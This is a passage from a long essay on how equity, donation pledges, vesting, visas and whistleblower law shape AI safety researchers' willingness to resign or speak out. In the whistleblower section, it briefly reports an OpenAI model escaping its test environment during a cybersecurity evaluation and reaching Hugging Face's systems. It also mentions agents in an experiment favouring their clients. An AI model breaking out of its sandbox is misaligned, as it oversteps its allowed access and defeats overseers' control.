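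But she would gain credibility. Jacob Coxon had already resigned when he told Mills that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. An employee who had refused stock could say the same while still seeing each new model's test results, and few people have both that access and no financial interest. Thomas once considered committing all of his equity to charity or never taking possession of it, mainly so that the company would have one visibly unbiased employee "when things got crazy". But outsiders would need to be able to verify the refusal and know that the company couldn't quietly reverse it with a new grant.

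Carlsmith also worried that if every safety researcher were expected to refuse equity, safety jobs would pay far less than jobs making the models more capable, because equity is a large part of total pay. Some strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose the other jobs. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash, but a researcher can't arrange that alone.

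A company can give staff a say without giving them a financial interest. Anthropic's Class E shares carry votes but no economic rights, so they give an employee no reason to want a higher share price. They slightly discourage employees from joining a competitor, because anyone who does so loses them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. That rule wouldn't apply to someone moving to a university or a nonprofit.

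### Selling the stock

Pilar can sell only vested shares, so selling doesn't reduce the $6 million she would forfeit by resigning. It does reduce her stake in the share price. If she sold all $4 million of her vested shares, a halving of the price would cost her $3 million instead of $5 million.

Hamid would benefit less, because more of his stock is unvested. If the lock-up let him sell every vested share today, a halving of the share price would cost him about $5 million before tax, instead of $7 million. Selling helps someone who has resigned much more, because she can sell her whole stake.

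Anyone holding vested shares can usefully ask whether she would buy them today with cash. If Pilar had $4 million in the bank, she probably wouldn't put it all into her employer's stock, since her salary already depends on the company. Apart from tax, keeping the shares is financially the same as buying them. If she sells, she misses any later rise, as the Anthropic staff who sold in February 2026 did.

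A safety researcher at a listed company may not be legally free to sell her shares when she wants to. American law generally forbids employees to trade their company's shares while they know something important that investors don't, and Pilar's alarming test result might well count. If she sold the morning after seeing it, she could be breaking the law, and if she waited, she would have to decide how forcefully to warn people while she still owned the shares.

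She can avoid much of this by setting up a trading plan under a regulation called Rule 10b5-1. At a time when she has no inside information, she gives a broker written instructions to sell a set number of shares on set dates. After a waiting period, the sales go ahead whatever she learns at work. She also no longer has to decide every quarter whether to hold or sell. She could also reduce her stake by buying a contract that pays out if the shares fall, but many listed companies forbid their staff to do this.

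A researcher who sells her equity may still have a financial interest in AI, depending on what she does with the proceeds. Carlsmith said he already owned shares in several public companies whose value depends on AI. Moving money from Anthropic into companies like those would leave him with a similar but smaller financial interest. A broad stock market fund also holds some of them.

Some staff seem to have put money from selling Anthropic shares back into the company's stock. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, someone was disappointed that nobody had done anything interesting with the money from an earlier share sale. An employee who helps colleagues plan their donations replied that many people had probably used it to exercise more stock options, because of the tax advantages. If the shares kept rising, they would have much more to give away later, so this may have been a sensible plan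 for a donor.

### Anthropic's donation match

Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The match covers up to half of a longer-serving employee's equity and up to a quarter of a newer employee's. Anthropic advertised the better terms to recruits in 2022, but by 2025 it had reduced them. People who had already pledged on the old terms seem to have kept them.

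About half of the staff take part. Canelakes cited a TechCrunch estimate that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would attract about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. Those totals imply that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock earns the higher rate. Most of the staff's wealth is still private, since $23 billion is less than a tenth of the value of their options and RSUs at the same price.

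The match gives away part of the company, which leaves other shareholders owning less of it. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before listing included a large non-cash expense linked to its charitable giving.

Pledged shares take time to reach charities. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Some will put it into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let the donor recommend grants later. These funds have no minimum yearly payout, so the money could stay there for years. If the fund keeps the shares, the amount charities receive will also depend on the share price.

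Thomas pledged half of his equity, the most that his match covers, in what he describes as a legally binding pledge. He expects to give away most of the rest too. But he now thinks the pledge may have been a mistake, because the pledged equity can go only to charities whose tax status bars them from supporting political candidates and limits their lobbying. He thinks the benefits of political giving might outweigh the match and the tax relief. A researcher who believes that only legislation can make AI safe has the same reason to hesitate before pledging.

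### How a pledge changes the stake

Suppose Pilar's company offers the three-for-one match, and she pledges half of her $10 million. She keeps $5 million. The charities get her other $5 million and $15 million from the company, or $20 million in total. If the share price then halves, she loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million.

| | Her loss if the price halves | Charities' loss if the price halves | Stock she would lose by resigning |
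|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $5 million | none | $6 million |
| Gives up the unvested stock | $2 million | none | none |
| Sells the vested stock | $3 million | none | $6 million |
| Pledges half of everything | $2.5 million | $10 million | $3 million |

The pledge halves Pilar's personal stake in the share price in dollars, but if the remaining $5 million is all she has, losing half of it might hurt about as much as losing half of $10 million would have. She now also wants the price to stay up for the charities' sake.

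Whether the two motives together are stronger than the original one depends on how much she cares about the charities. If she values a dollar for charity *w* times as much as a dollar for herself, a halving costs her $5 million without the pledge and the equivalent of (2.5 + 10*w*) million dollars with it. The two motives together are therefore stronger when *w* is more than 0.25.

The pledge itself takes $5 million from her and gives charities $20 million, so by her own values it is worth making if 20*w* is more than 5, which is the same threshold of *w* = 0.25. The thresholds match because, if she prefers the new arrangement at today's share price, she also has more to lose when that price halves. An employee who pledges because she cares about the charities will therefore care more about the share price afterwards, while one who pledges to impress her friends might care less.

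The later terms have the same effect on a smaller scale. If Hamid pledged a quarter of his $14 million, he would keep $10.5 million and the charities would receive $7 million. If the equity then lost half its value, it would cost him $5.25 million, compared with $7 million without the pledge, and the charities would lose $3.5 million.

The charitable motive may also be harder to notice. Pilar would be embarrassed to write that she lowered her estimate of the danger because she wanted a bigger house, but she might not mind writing that a delay would cost malaria charities $10 million. That loss could be a fair consideration when deciding about a release, but like the house, it has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

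### Whether colleagues' pledges already create the motive

Thomas has a good reply, which is that his donations would support much the same causes as those of other employees, who together hold far more stock. So even before he pledged anything, he had "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" to want Anthropic to succeed as he did afterward. He thinks most people reading his comment were in the same position.

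The published estimates support him. Employees' pledges and the matching shares come to about $76 billion, so a $20 million pledge is less than 0.03% of the total. If the share price halved, the charities would lose about $38 billion whether or not one more researcher had pledged.

Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Canelakes cited a report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50. At that price, the fund could hold 7% of the company instead of 5% and be worth about 2.1 times as much as at the offer price. When the shares fell from $95 to $87.64 in the first days of trading, the fund, the employees' pledges and the match lost about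 $12 billion in combined value.

Researchers at OpenAI may feel a similar pull. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Thomas's reply is weaker for a donor whose colleagues won't support her causes. If Pilar wanted to fund a campaign to halt frontier AI development, few of her colleagues might give to it, and her own $20 million could be most of its budget. She would then have a strong new reason to want a high share price, even though the campaign would probably lower it. The reply also covers only what a donor has reason to want, and people can be more attached to their own gift than its share of the total justifies. A fund in Pilar's name might influence her more than billions of dollars in her colleagues' funds.

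If Thomas is right, though, a researcher who cares about these charities has an altruistic reason to hope that the company does well, even if she refuses every share. She can't sell that interest as she could sell shares, so she can only avoid letting it affect her estimate of how dangerous the models are.

The money may also influence people outside the company. Pollard described nonprofits preparing to expand, and cited an estimate that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. An AI safety group that expects some of that money has a reason to soften its criticism of the companies whose shares will fund the donations. Before Pilar asks someone at a nonprofit for impartial advice about quitting, she should find out whether the nonprofit hopes for donations from her colleagues.

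### How a pledge affects resigning

If Pilar pledges only vested shares, resigning shouldn't change what the charities get from her, as long as the company still matches the gifts of former staff. Pledging unvested shares is riskier. If she forfeited them by resigning, the charities would lose both the pledged shares and the match.

If she had pledged half of her equity, $3 million of her unvested stock would go to charity, and the company would add $9 million. Resigning would then cost her $3 million instead of $6 million, but it would also cost the charities $12 million. This makes leaving harder for anyone who cares enough about the charities to pledge.

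Planning to donate equity can be a legitimate reason to stay. If a malaria charity can prevent one death for $5,000, donating $12 million would prevent 2,400. Pilar can compare that with what she would achieve by leaving. If the serious harm she fears means a million deaths, her resignation would have to lower its probability by about a quarter of a percentage point to prevent as many deaths on average. Whether or not she believes it would, she can at least argue about the figure openly.

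The size of this cost depends on the plan document, and Anthropic filed its version with the prospectus. Before pledging, an employee should check what happens to unvested pledged shares when someone leaves, whether a former employee still gets the match on vested shares, and whether being fired changes either answer. The rule on matching vested shares matters most to people who want to resign before spring 2027, because many of them can't yet hand over most of the shares they have promised. An unlisted company may also restrict any transfer of its shares, so its staff should check whether they can give them away at all.

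Pilar could avoid most of the problem by pledging her $4 million in vested shares and none of her unvested stock. The charities would receive $16 million, and if the match still applied after she left, they would lose nothing when she resigned. But she would have given away all the money she could have lived on after quitting. If she instead pledged $2 million and sold the other $2 million as soon as she could, she would have about $1 million after tax and the charities would get $8 million.

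### Binding and revocable pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the $83 offer price, that is about $112 billion, an average of $16 billion each. The company's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients undecided, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

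The difference affects their conflicts of interest. An employee who has made a binding pledge can't get the money back, so she no longer has a private reason to protect it. A founder can still change his mind and keep the $16 billion, because he has the legal right to all $20 billion. Anyone assessing his incentives should use the full figure until he gives the shares away, though he may sincerely think of the $16 billion as already belonging to charity and count only the other $4 billion as his private interest. The $4 billion alone is a much larger stake than almost any employee has.

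A founder who doesn't yet know which causes will need money most has an honest reason to prefer a revocable promise. Thomas's second thoughts show how a binding pledge can rule out what later looks like the best use of the money. But some sceptics doubt that the founders will follow through, since few people keep promises like this.

Giving away the shares wouldn't end the founders' control, either. They will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Sataua reported that a founder can help decide how to cast those votes while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares he held at the listing. An average founder could therefore donate 98% of his stake, keep about $400 million and retain his influence. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, which limits that influence. Rijo also found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities under agreements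 that the charities can't revoke.

The founders' control makes their financial stake more important to a researcher deciding how far to trust their judgment about safety, because they can act on a biased belief in a way that Pilar can't. They could reduce that doubt by making part of the pledge binding now, even though the lock-up still prevents them from handing over the shares.

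## Changes to pay, contracts and law that would make leaving easier

Researchers can save money, sell shares and see an immigration lawyer, but only companies and governments can change grant agreements and visa rules. Most proposed changes weaken only one of the pressures on a researcher. For example, a law that makes it safer for researchers to speak out may not reduce the money they lose by resigning.

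### Cash pay for risk evaluators

Frontier AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, called this an extreme conflict of interest and proposed paying the people who make these safety decisions in cash instead.

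Cash would remove an evaluator's stake in the share price. Whether it would also make resigning cheaper depends on when the company switches. Hamid joined Anthropic in 2025 with a $2 million grant that is now worth $14 million, and $9.9 million of it has not vested. These are the effects of three arrangements, before tax and leaving out his salary:

| | Future pay he would lose by resigning now | His loss if the share price halves |
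|---|---|---|
| Stock, as now | $9.9 million | $7 million |
| Cash instead of stock since he joined | $1.4 million | none |
| Unvested stock swapped for cash today, paid monthly until 2029 | $9.9 million | $2 million |

If Anthropic had paid the researcher in cash instead of stock from the start, he would have earned an extra $500,000 a year in cash, and a rising share price could not have turned that pay into a fortune he has to stay to collect. Swapping his unvested stock for cash now would keep news about the share price from swaying his judgment, but he would still give up just as much money by resigning.

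In 2024, the usual objection to replacing equity with cash was that companies didn't have the money. In the discussion of Scholl's post, one person estimated that doing so for 1,000 researchers and engineers would cost about $600 million a year. Others replied that a successful company could raise the money by selling more shares, and that only a small fraction of the staff evaluate risks.

The objection is much weaker now. Paying 100 evaluators $1.5 million each in cash, to match OpenAI's average stock compensation per employee in 2025, would cost $150 million a year. That is about 0.13% of what Anthropic reported raising by selling shares at its listing. Paying all 5,300 of Anthropic's staff at that rate would cost about $8 billion a year. Anthropic could raise that much but might prefer to spend it on computing power.

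Joe Carlsmith, who took Anthropic equity despite the conflict of interest, distinguished several policies that people tend to treat as one. A company could pay everyone in cash, which would remove the conflict for its leaders too. It could pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay comparable with other people's. Or it could pay safety staff less, which might push good researchers into making models more capable instead. Scholl's proposal is closest to the second option.

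"Comparable" is hard to define, though. Stock equal in value to a cash payment on the day Hamid joined would have been worth $12 million more than the cash by November 2026. A candidate who expects another rise like that will want the stock, and a company that compensates evaluators for missing the rise gives them a stake in the share price again. A fairer substitute might be cash that evaluators can invest in a broad fund, with a yearly review of their pay against what rivals offer.

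The more serious objection is that the company would have to count as evaluators both the people who run the tests and those who decide on the results, who include executives with far more equity than any tester. Paying only the testers in cash would leave the release decision to people who hold stock. Testers who hope to move to a better-paid team that still receives stock would also have a reason not to annoy its manager. In the valuation experiment, agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients, so cash would not make anyone neutral.

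No frontier company is known to have adopted the proposal. One reader of Scholl's post thought the proposal valuable partly because the change looks easy, so outsiders can infer something about the priorities of a company that declines to make it.

### Vesting without a cliff

A cliff gives a new recruit a strong reason to keep quiet and stay until the first vesting date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would drop the cliff. The Wall Street Journal got the news from unnamed people. The same report said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made a similar change that summer. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff when Jacob Coxon joined in May 2026.

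An employee whose $4 million grant vests evenly over four years gains $1 million by staying for the last month before a 12-month cliff. With a six-month cliff, the last month adds $500,000. Without a cliff, each month of work adds about $83,000. If Coxon had held a grant of that size with no cliff, he would have kept about $333,000 when he resigned after four months.

Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that OpenAI wanted new staff to be bolder at work, because they would no longer lose all their equity if dismissed early. The change wasn't made for people with doubts about safety, but it protects any new employee who annoys a manager. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him shortly before his first equity vested, would have kept some of it under the new rule.

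Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thought most startups were unlikely to drop the cliff too. Walker works at Carta, which keeps share records for private companies, and saw the change as a way to compete for scarce engineers. An ordinary startup has less reason to drop the cliff, which it uses to avoid giving shares to a recruit who turns out badly.

But dropping the cliff helps only in the first months of a job. Hamid passed any cliff long ago, so the change would not reduce his $9.9 million. Shorter vesting periods would do more. If a company granted one year's stock at a time, with monthly vesting, nobody would ever have more than a year's grant to lose. Companies would dislike this because rivals could hire their best people at much lower cost if those people had less stock to give up.

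### Equal access to share sales

If former staff could sell vested shares on the same terms as current staff, resigning would not make those shares harder to sell. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that controlling share sales gives companies unusual power over staff, because someone who can't sell may sign almost anything to be included in the next sale.

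In June 2024, OpenAI promised current and former employees equal limits on selling their shares. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that OpenAI arranged a sale that December in which roughly 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million in shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI's October 2025 share sale and Anthropic's in February 2026 were also open to former staff.

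These are good signs, but a company can reverse a policy. It would be safer for the grant agreement to promise former staff the same price, limit and date as current staff. However, investors in a private sale may want only a limited number of shares, so letting former employees sell would leave current employees able to sell fewer. A company may reasonably want to reward those who still work for it, but it could do so with pay, without stopping former staff from selling shares they have already earned.

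For Anthropic's staff the matter is less pressing now that the shares trade publicly. They need only equal treatment under the lock-up.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreement became public, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, because the companies kept so much information to themselves. They asked for four commitments:

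1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no interference with vested pay as a punishment for it.
2. An anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture in which staff can raise concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

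The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four of the current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while still working at one of the companies.

Some of the commitments require much more of a company than others. William Saunders, one of the signatories, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the first covers public information and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential. A company that agrees to it gives up little except a way to avoid embarrassment. The fourth would require a company to accept leaks of confidential material if its reporting process is inadequate, and the company and the employee will probably disagree about whether it is.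 An employee could also misjudge the danger of publishing and, for example, reveal how to get around a model's safeguards.

Companies have gone furthest on non-disparagement terms. *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), credits Daniel Kokotajlo's disclosures, the letter and a complaint to the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with getting both OpenAI and Anthropic to cancel these terms. Anthropic's case was milder. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in July 2024 that the company had included such terms in some severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity, and that it was removing them. AIWI doesn't report a similar change at Google DeepMind.

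A complete ban could leave some people with less money when they quit, because a company that can't buy silence may offer less severance, even to someone who never meant to speak in public. An exception for agreements that come with genuine extra pay would let leavers still take that money, but it would also let a company buy the silence of the people who know most, as OpenAI tried to do with Aschenbrenner. Even a complete ban would apply only to criticism. Leavers would still owe the company confidentiality and lose any unvested stock.

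### Notice periods and non-competes in Britain

California generally refuses to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for some time. British courts will enforce one if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed paid non-competes of up to a year on some of its British staff. Long notice periods, often several months for senior staff, can have a similar effect if the company keeps the person employed but away from work, which is called garden leave.

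In November 2025 the British government published options for restricting non-competes, including a ban and a limit on their length. Reform would mainly help unhappy researchers move more quickly to other frontier companies, because a charity or university is less likely to count as a competitor. Employers can also fairly argue that a researcher who moves straight to a rival takes knowledge of their plans along.

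A paid restriction may even suit someone who wants to leave the industry, because it gives them a year's income while they decide what to do. But they may have to stay silent during garden leave, since they are still employed. For a visa holder, garden leave presumably also delays when the employer has to report that the job has ended.

### Legal funds and living costs

AIWI lists three organisations that support AI whistleblowers with free legal advice and grants. They decide case by case, and none publishes a standard grant amount.

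| | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees of outside lawyers | yes | limited | yes |
| Living costs during legal proceedings | no | yes | yes |
| Help with changing career | no | yes | yes |
| Where the legal problem can be | United States | worldwide | worldwide |

LASST, founded in 2024 by the litigator Tyler Whitmer, runs the fund most closely aimed at AI safety. According to AIWI's *LASST*, whistleblowers don't have to prove that they need the money, and the fund can also help journalists or relatives who supported them. It is unclear whether the fund still operates. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it as inactive, while AIWI presents it as open. A researcher should check with LASST before relying on it.

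AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case run from $20,000 to $200,000 and that whistleblowers' later income averages 7–10% less a year. A $200,000 grant would make an enormous difference to someone facing a lawsuit, but it equals about 2% of Hamid's unvested stock. These funds remove the fear of a legal bill and cover some months of rent, but they are not designed to replace equity on that scale.

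They also don't pay people simply for resigning. Pilar would qualify for little if she left without a dispute with her company and disclosed nothing. A new fund could offer such people a year's income while they look for other work. Supporting 20 people a year at $200,000 each would cost $4 million, a small sum beside the $23 billion that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity. Hamid would lose $5.1 million after tax by moving to a nonprofit, so replacing his loss alone would cost more than supporting all 20 people for a year.

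A fund that pays people to quit would give some of them a financial reason to conclude that they should, and a donor who wants the industry to shrink might like that effect. The fund could reduce the effect by paying for time off from which researchers can return, or by offering the same grant to those who decide to stay and take unpaid leave to think, though the company would have to agree to the leave.

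A fund also has to be careful about supporting leavers who break a contract. After OpenAI's exit agreement became known, someone suggested guaranteeing the legal fees of anyone who broke it. Someone else pointed out that damages could be far larger than the fees, and that promising support in advance might let the company sue the fund for encouraging the breach. Paying afterwards would be safer for the fund but less reassuring to the person deciding whether to speak.

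### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws mostly forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing, but frontier researchers often worry about things that are legal. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important existing law for staff in California is section 1102.5 of the state's labour code, which protects people who report legal violations to the government or inside the company. It doesn't protect people who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

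Sayidali and colleagues give the recent example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

Newer rules try to close this gap in different ways:

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | European Union |
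|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff who assess or manage serious risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Staff, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law | A breach of the EU's AI Act |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not passed | Protection due from August 2026 |

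SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Pilar could probably meet it if she fears that kind of harm, and her testing job puts her in the protected group. An engineer who trains the same model and shares her fear may not be in that group. The law also requires large developers to give the protected group an anonymous internal channel, part of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for.

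OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill because it would protect more people and more kinds of report. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups supported it. Bullock and Arnold (2025) trace the political interest to OpenAI's exit agreement and the letter that followed.

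Congress has not passed it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A much wider draft law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has a part on whistleblowers. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September there was essentially no chance of any action on AI before the midterm elections. The defence bill was further along. By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), and the two chambers still had to settle a final text.

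The bill's definition of a danger has a weakness. It protects a report about the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found that phrase nowhere else in federal whistleblower law. A worker might have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any meeting as a response. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase. They work with AIWI and another group that campaigns for stronger laws, and three of the four also co-wrote the Sayidali article, so the two analyses are not independent.

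They also want the bill to stop companies from writing contracts that scare people out of reporting. The current bill would prevent a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but a worker who doesn't know that may never make one. The SEC prohibits impeding reports to it, and a company can violate that rule by imposing a restrictive agreement, even if nobody obeys the agreement. One case led to an $18 million penalty.

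The European Commission's AI Office opened its own channel for reports in November 2025. European rules can also protect someone who goes to the press, if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The American bill has no such provision, so it would not help a researcher who posted a warning online, as Coxon did. But the European rules mainly help people who work in the EU, which leaves out researchers in San Francisco and at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. British law has its own protection for workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger.

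Companies object that broad protection could expose trade secrets, and that a worker about to be fired for poor performance could file a report to delay the dismissal. The second concern would be greater under a change that Gitau and colleagues recommend, which would have courts presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation. California already has such a presumption. The company can rebut it with evidence, so a well-documented dismissal should survive. Which side has to prove its case could matter a great deal in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, where the two sides give opposite reasons.

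### What these laws would do for lost stock

A researcher who resigns because she thinks the work is dangerous normally still loses her unvested stock under all of these laws protecting disclosures, since nobody has retaliated against her.

Even a researcher whose company fires her for making a report may recover only part of her equity. The federal bill offers reinstatement, twice the back pay owed with interest, and other damages, but doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think it probably covers stock that had already vested. The law on unvested stock is unsettled, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options were not wages.

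The difference would be $14 million for someone like Hamid. If Anthropic fired him for a protected report and he won his case after two years, he would have lost $7.8 million in salary and stock at the current share price. Double back pay on his $400,000 salary alone would come to $1.6 million, about a fifth of that loss. If back pay included the stock, he would receive $15.6 million. Courts might also award the stock under another heading, but he would have to decide whether to report before knowing that.

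Gitau and colleagues propose adding equity to the definition of back pay, and Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence that defines taking back equity as illegal retaliation. Both changes are easy to draft, but a court would still have to value shares that may not trade anywhere and might have lost half their value by the time of the verdict. A company could also argue that the worker would have left before the shares vested anyway.

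### Cash awards

In principle, an award for reporting can make up for lost stock. American programmes, including the SEC's, pay 10–30% of what the government recovers, according to AIWI. For an award to match Hamid's $9.9 million, the government would have to recover between $33 million and $99 million. The average award under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, is about $140,000.

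Whistleblower awards seem to have encouraged reports of healthcare fraud, but most fears about a future model involve no legal violation and no money to recover. The federal AI bill contains no award. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a court could speed up the vesting of a successful whistleblower's stock. This would work somewhat like an award and scale with what the person had at stake. Faster vesting would also make reporting most profitable for people with the largest grants, and critics would say they had reported for the money.

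Now that Anthropic is a listed company, federal law also protects its employees if they report fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors something false about its safety testing, a tester could report that as a securities violation. This protection doesn't cover reports about a release the company has described honestly, even if the tester thinks it is too dangerous.

### More time for visa holders

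A longer grace period would let a foreign researcher resign before she has another sponsor. In 2023, an advisory body to President Biden recommended extending it from 60 days to 180. Pilar, whose nonprofit might get a decision on day 56, would then have 124 days to correct a refusal instead of four. She could also spend a few months writing without pay before looking for a sponsor. The present administration, however, has proposed abolishing the 60 days. A longer period would apply to every worker on these visas, so lawmakers would judge it as immigration policy and give little weight to the needs of a few hundred AI researchers.

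Gitau and colleagues make a narrower proposal, under which withdrawing a worker's visa petition to punish her for making a report would count as retaliation. The government would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. She would have to make a credible showing of retaliation, but would not have to win her case first. They modelled this on an earlier proposal, the POWER Act. Opponents will say that workers could file weak complaints to stay in the country, so it matters how strict the "credible showing" standard is. Like the other protections, this one would not help someone who resigns by choice.

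Companies could help without waiting for Congress. They could start green card applications as soon as a foreign researcher joins, and pay for an independent immigration lawyer. They could also offer a longer paid notice period, since the 60-day grace period starts only when employment ends, though a lawyer should check how officials would treat weeks without work. Companies have a reason not to do any of this, because the visa helps them keep people, but they may still want to if a rival offers the same.

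### Whether companies would lose their cautious staff

If leaving became easier, the people most worried about safety might go first and leave release decisions to colleagues who worry less. Some campaigners would accept that. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged researchers he had trained to leave. He admitted that he had played down the danger for years because he loved the work. Others think that a company with bad leaders needs more employees who are cautious.

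The effect of making it easier to leave depends on how many worried people stay and how many of them speak up. Suppose four of a company's ten testers are worried about a release. Stock and visas keep all four in their jobs, but only one dares to object. If leaving were easier, two might resign, and the other two might both object because they no longer feared dismissal. The company would then hear twice as many objections, despite losing half of its worried testers. If all four had already been objecting, it would hear half as many. Nobody has measured which case is closer to what happens at a frontier company.

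Using money to keep cautious employees may also preserve less caution than it seems to. A tester who stays for the stock and gradually talks herself into lowering her estimate of the risk from one in five to one in twenty would still be counted as a cautious employee. Making it easier to leave could also attract more cautious recruits, because joining is less risky for someone who knows she can leave.

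Departures can also have an effect outside the company. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation. It also credits calls for a slowdown by the companies' own chief executives, so it is hard to estimate how much of the surge was due to his resignation. A tenth such resignation would probably attract much less notice than the first.

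The worry that these changes would drive out cautious staff applies to some proposals more than others. A fund that pays only people who quit encourages cautious staff to go. Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity leaves their income about the same if they stay and gives them less reason to favour a release. Protection for internal reports also helps people who want to keep their jobs. A company that fears losing its cautious testers could adopt these last two changes first, without waiting for a new law.
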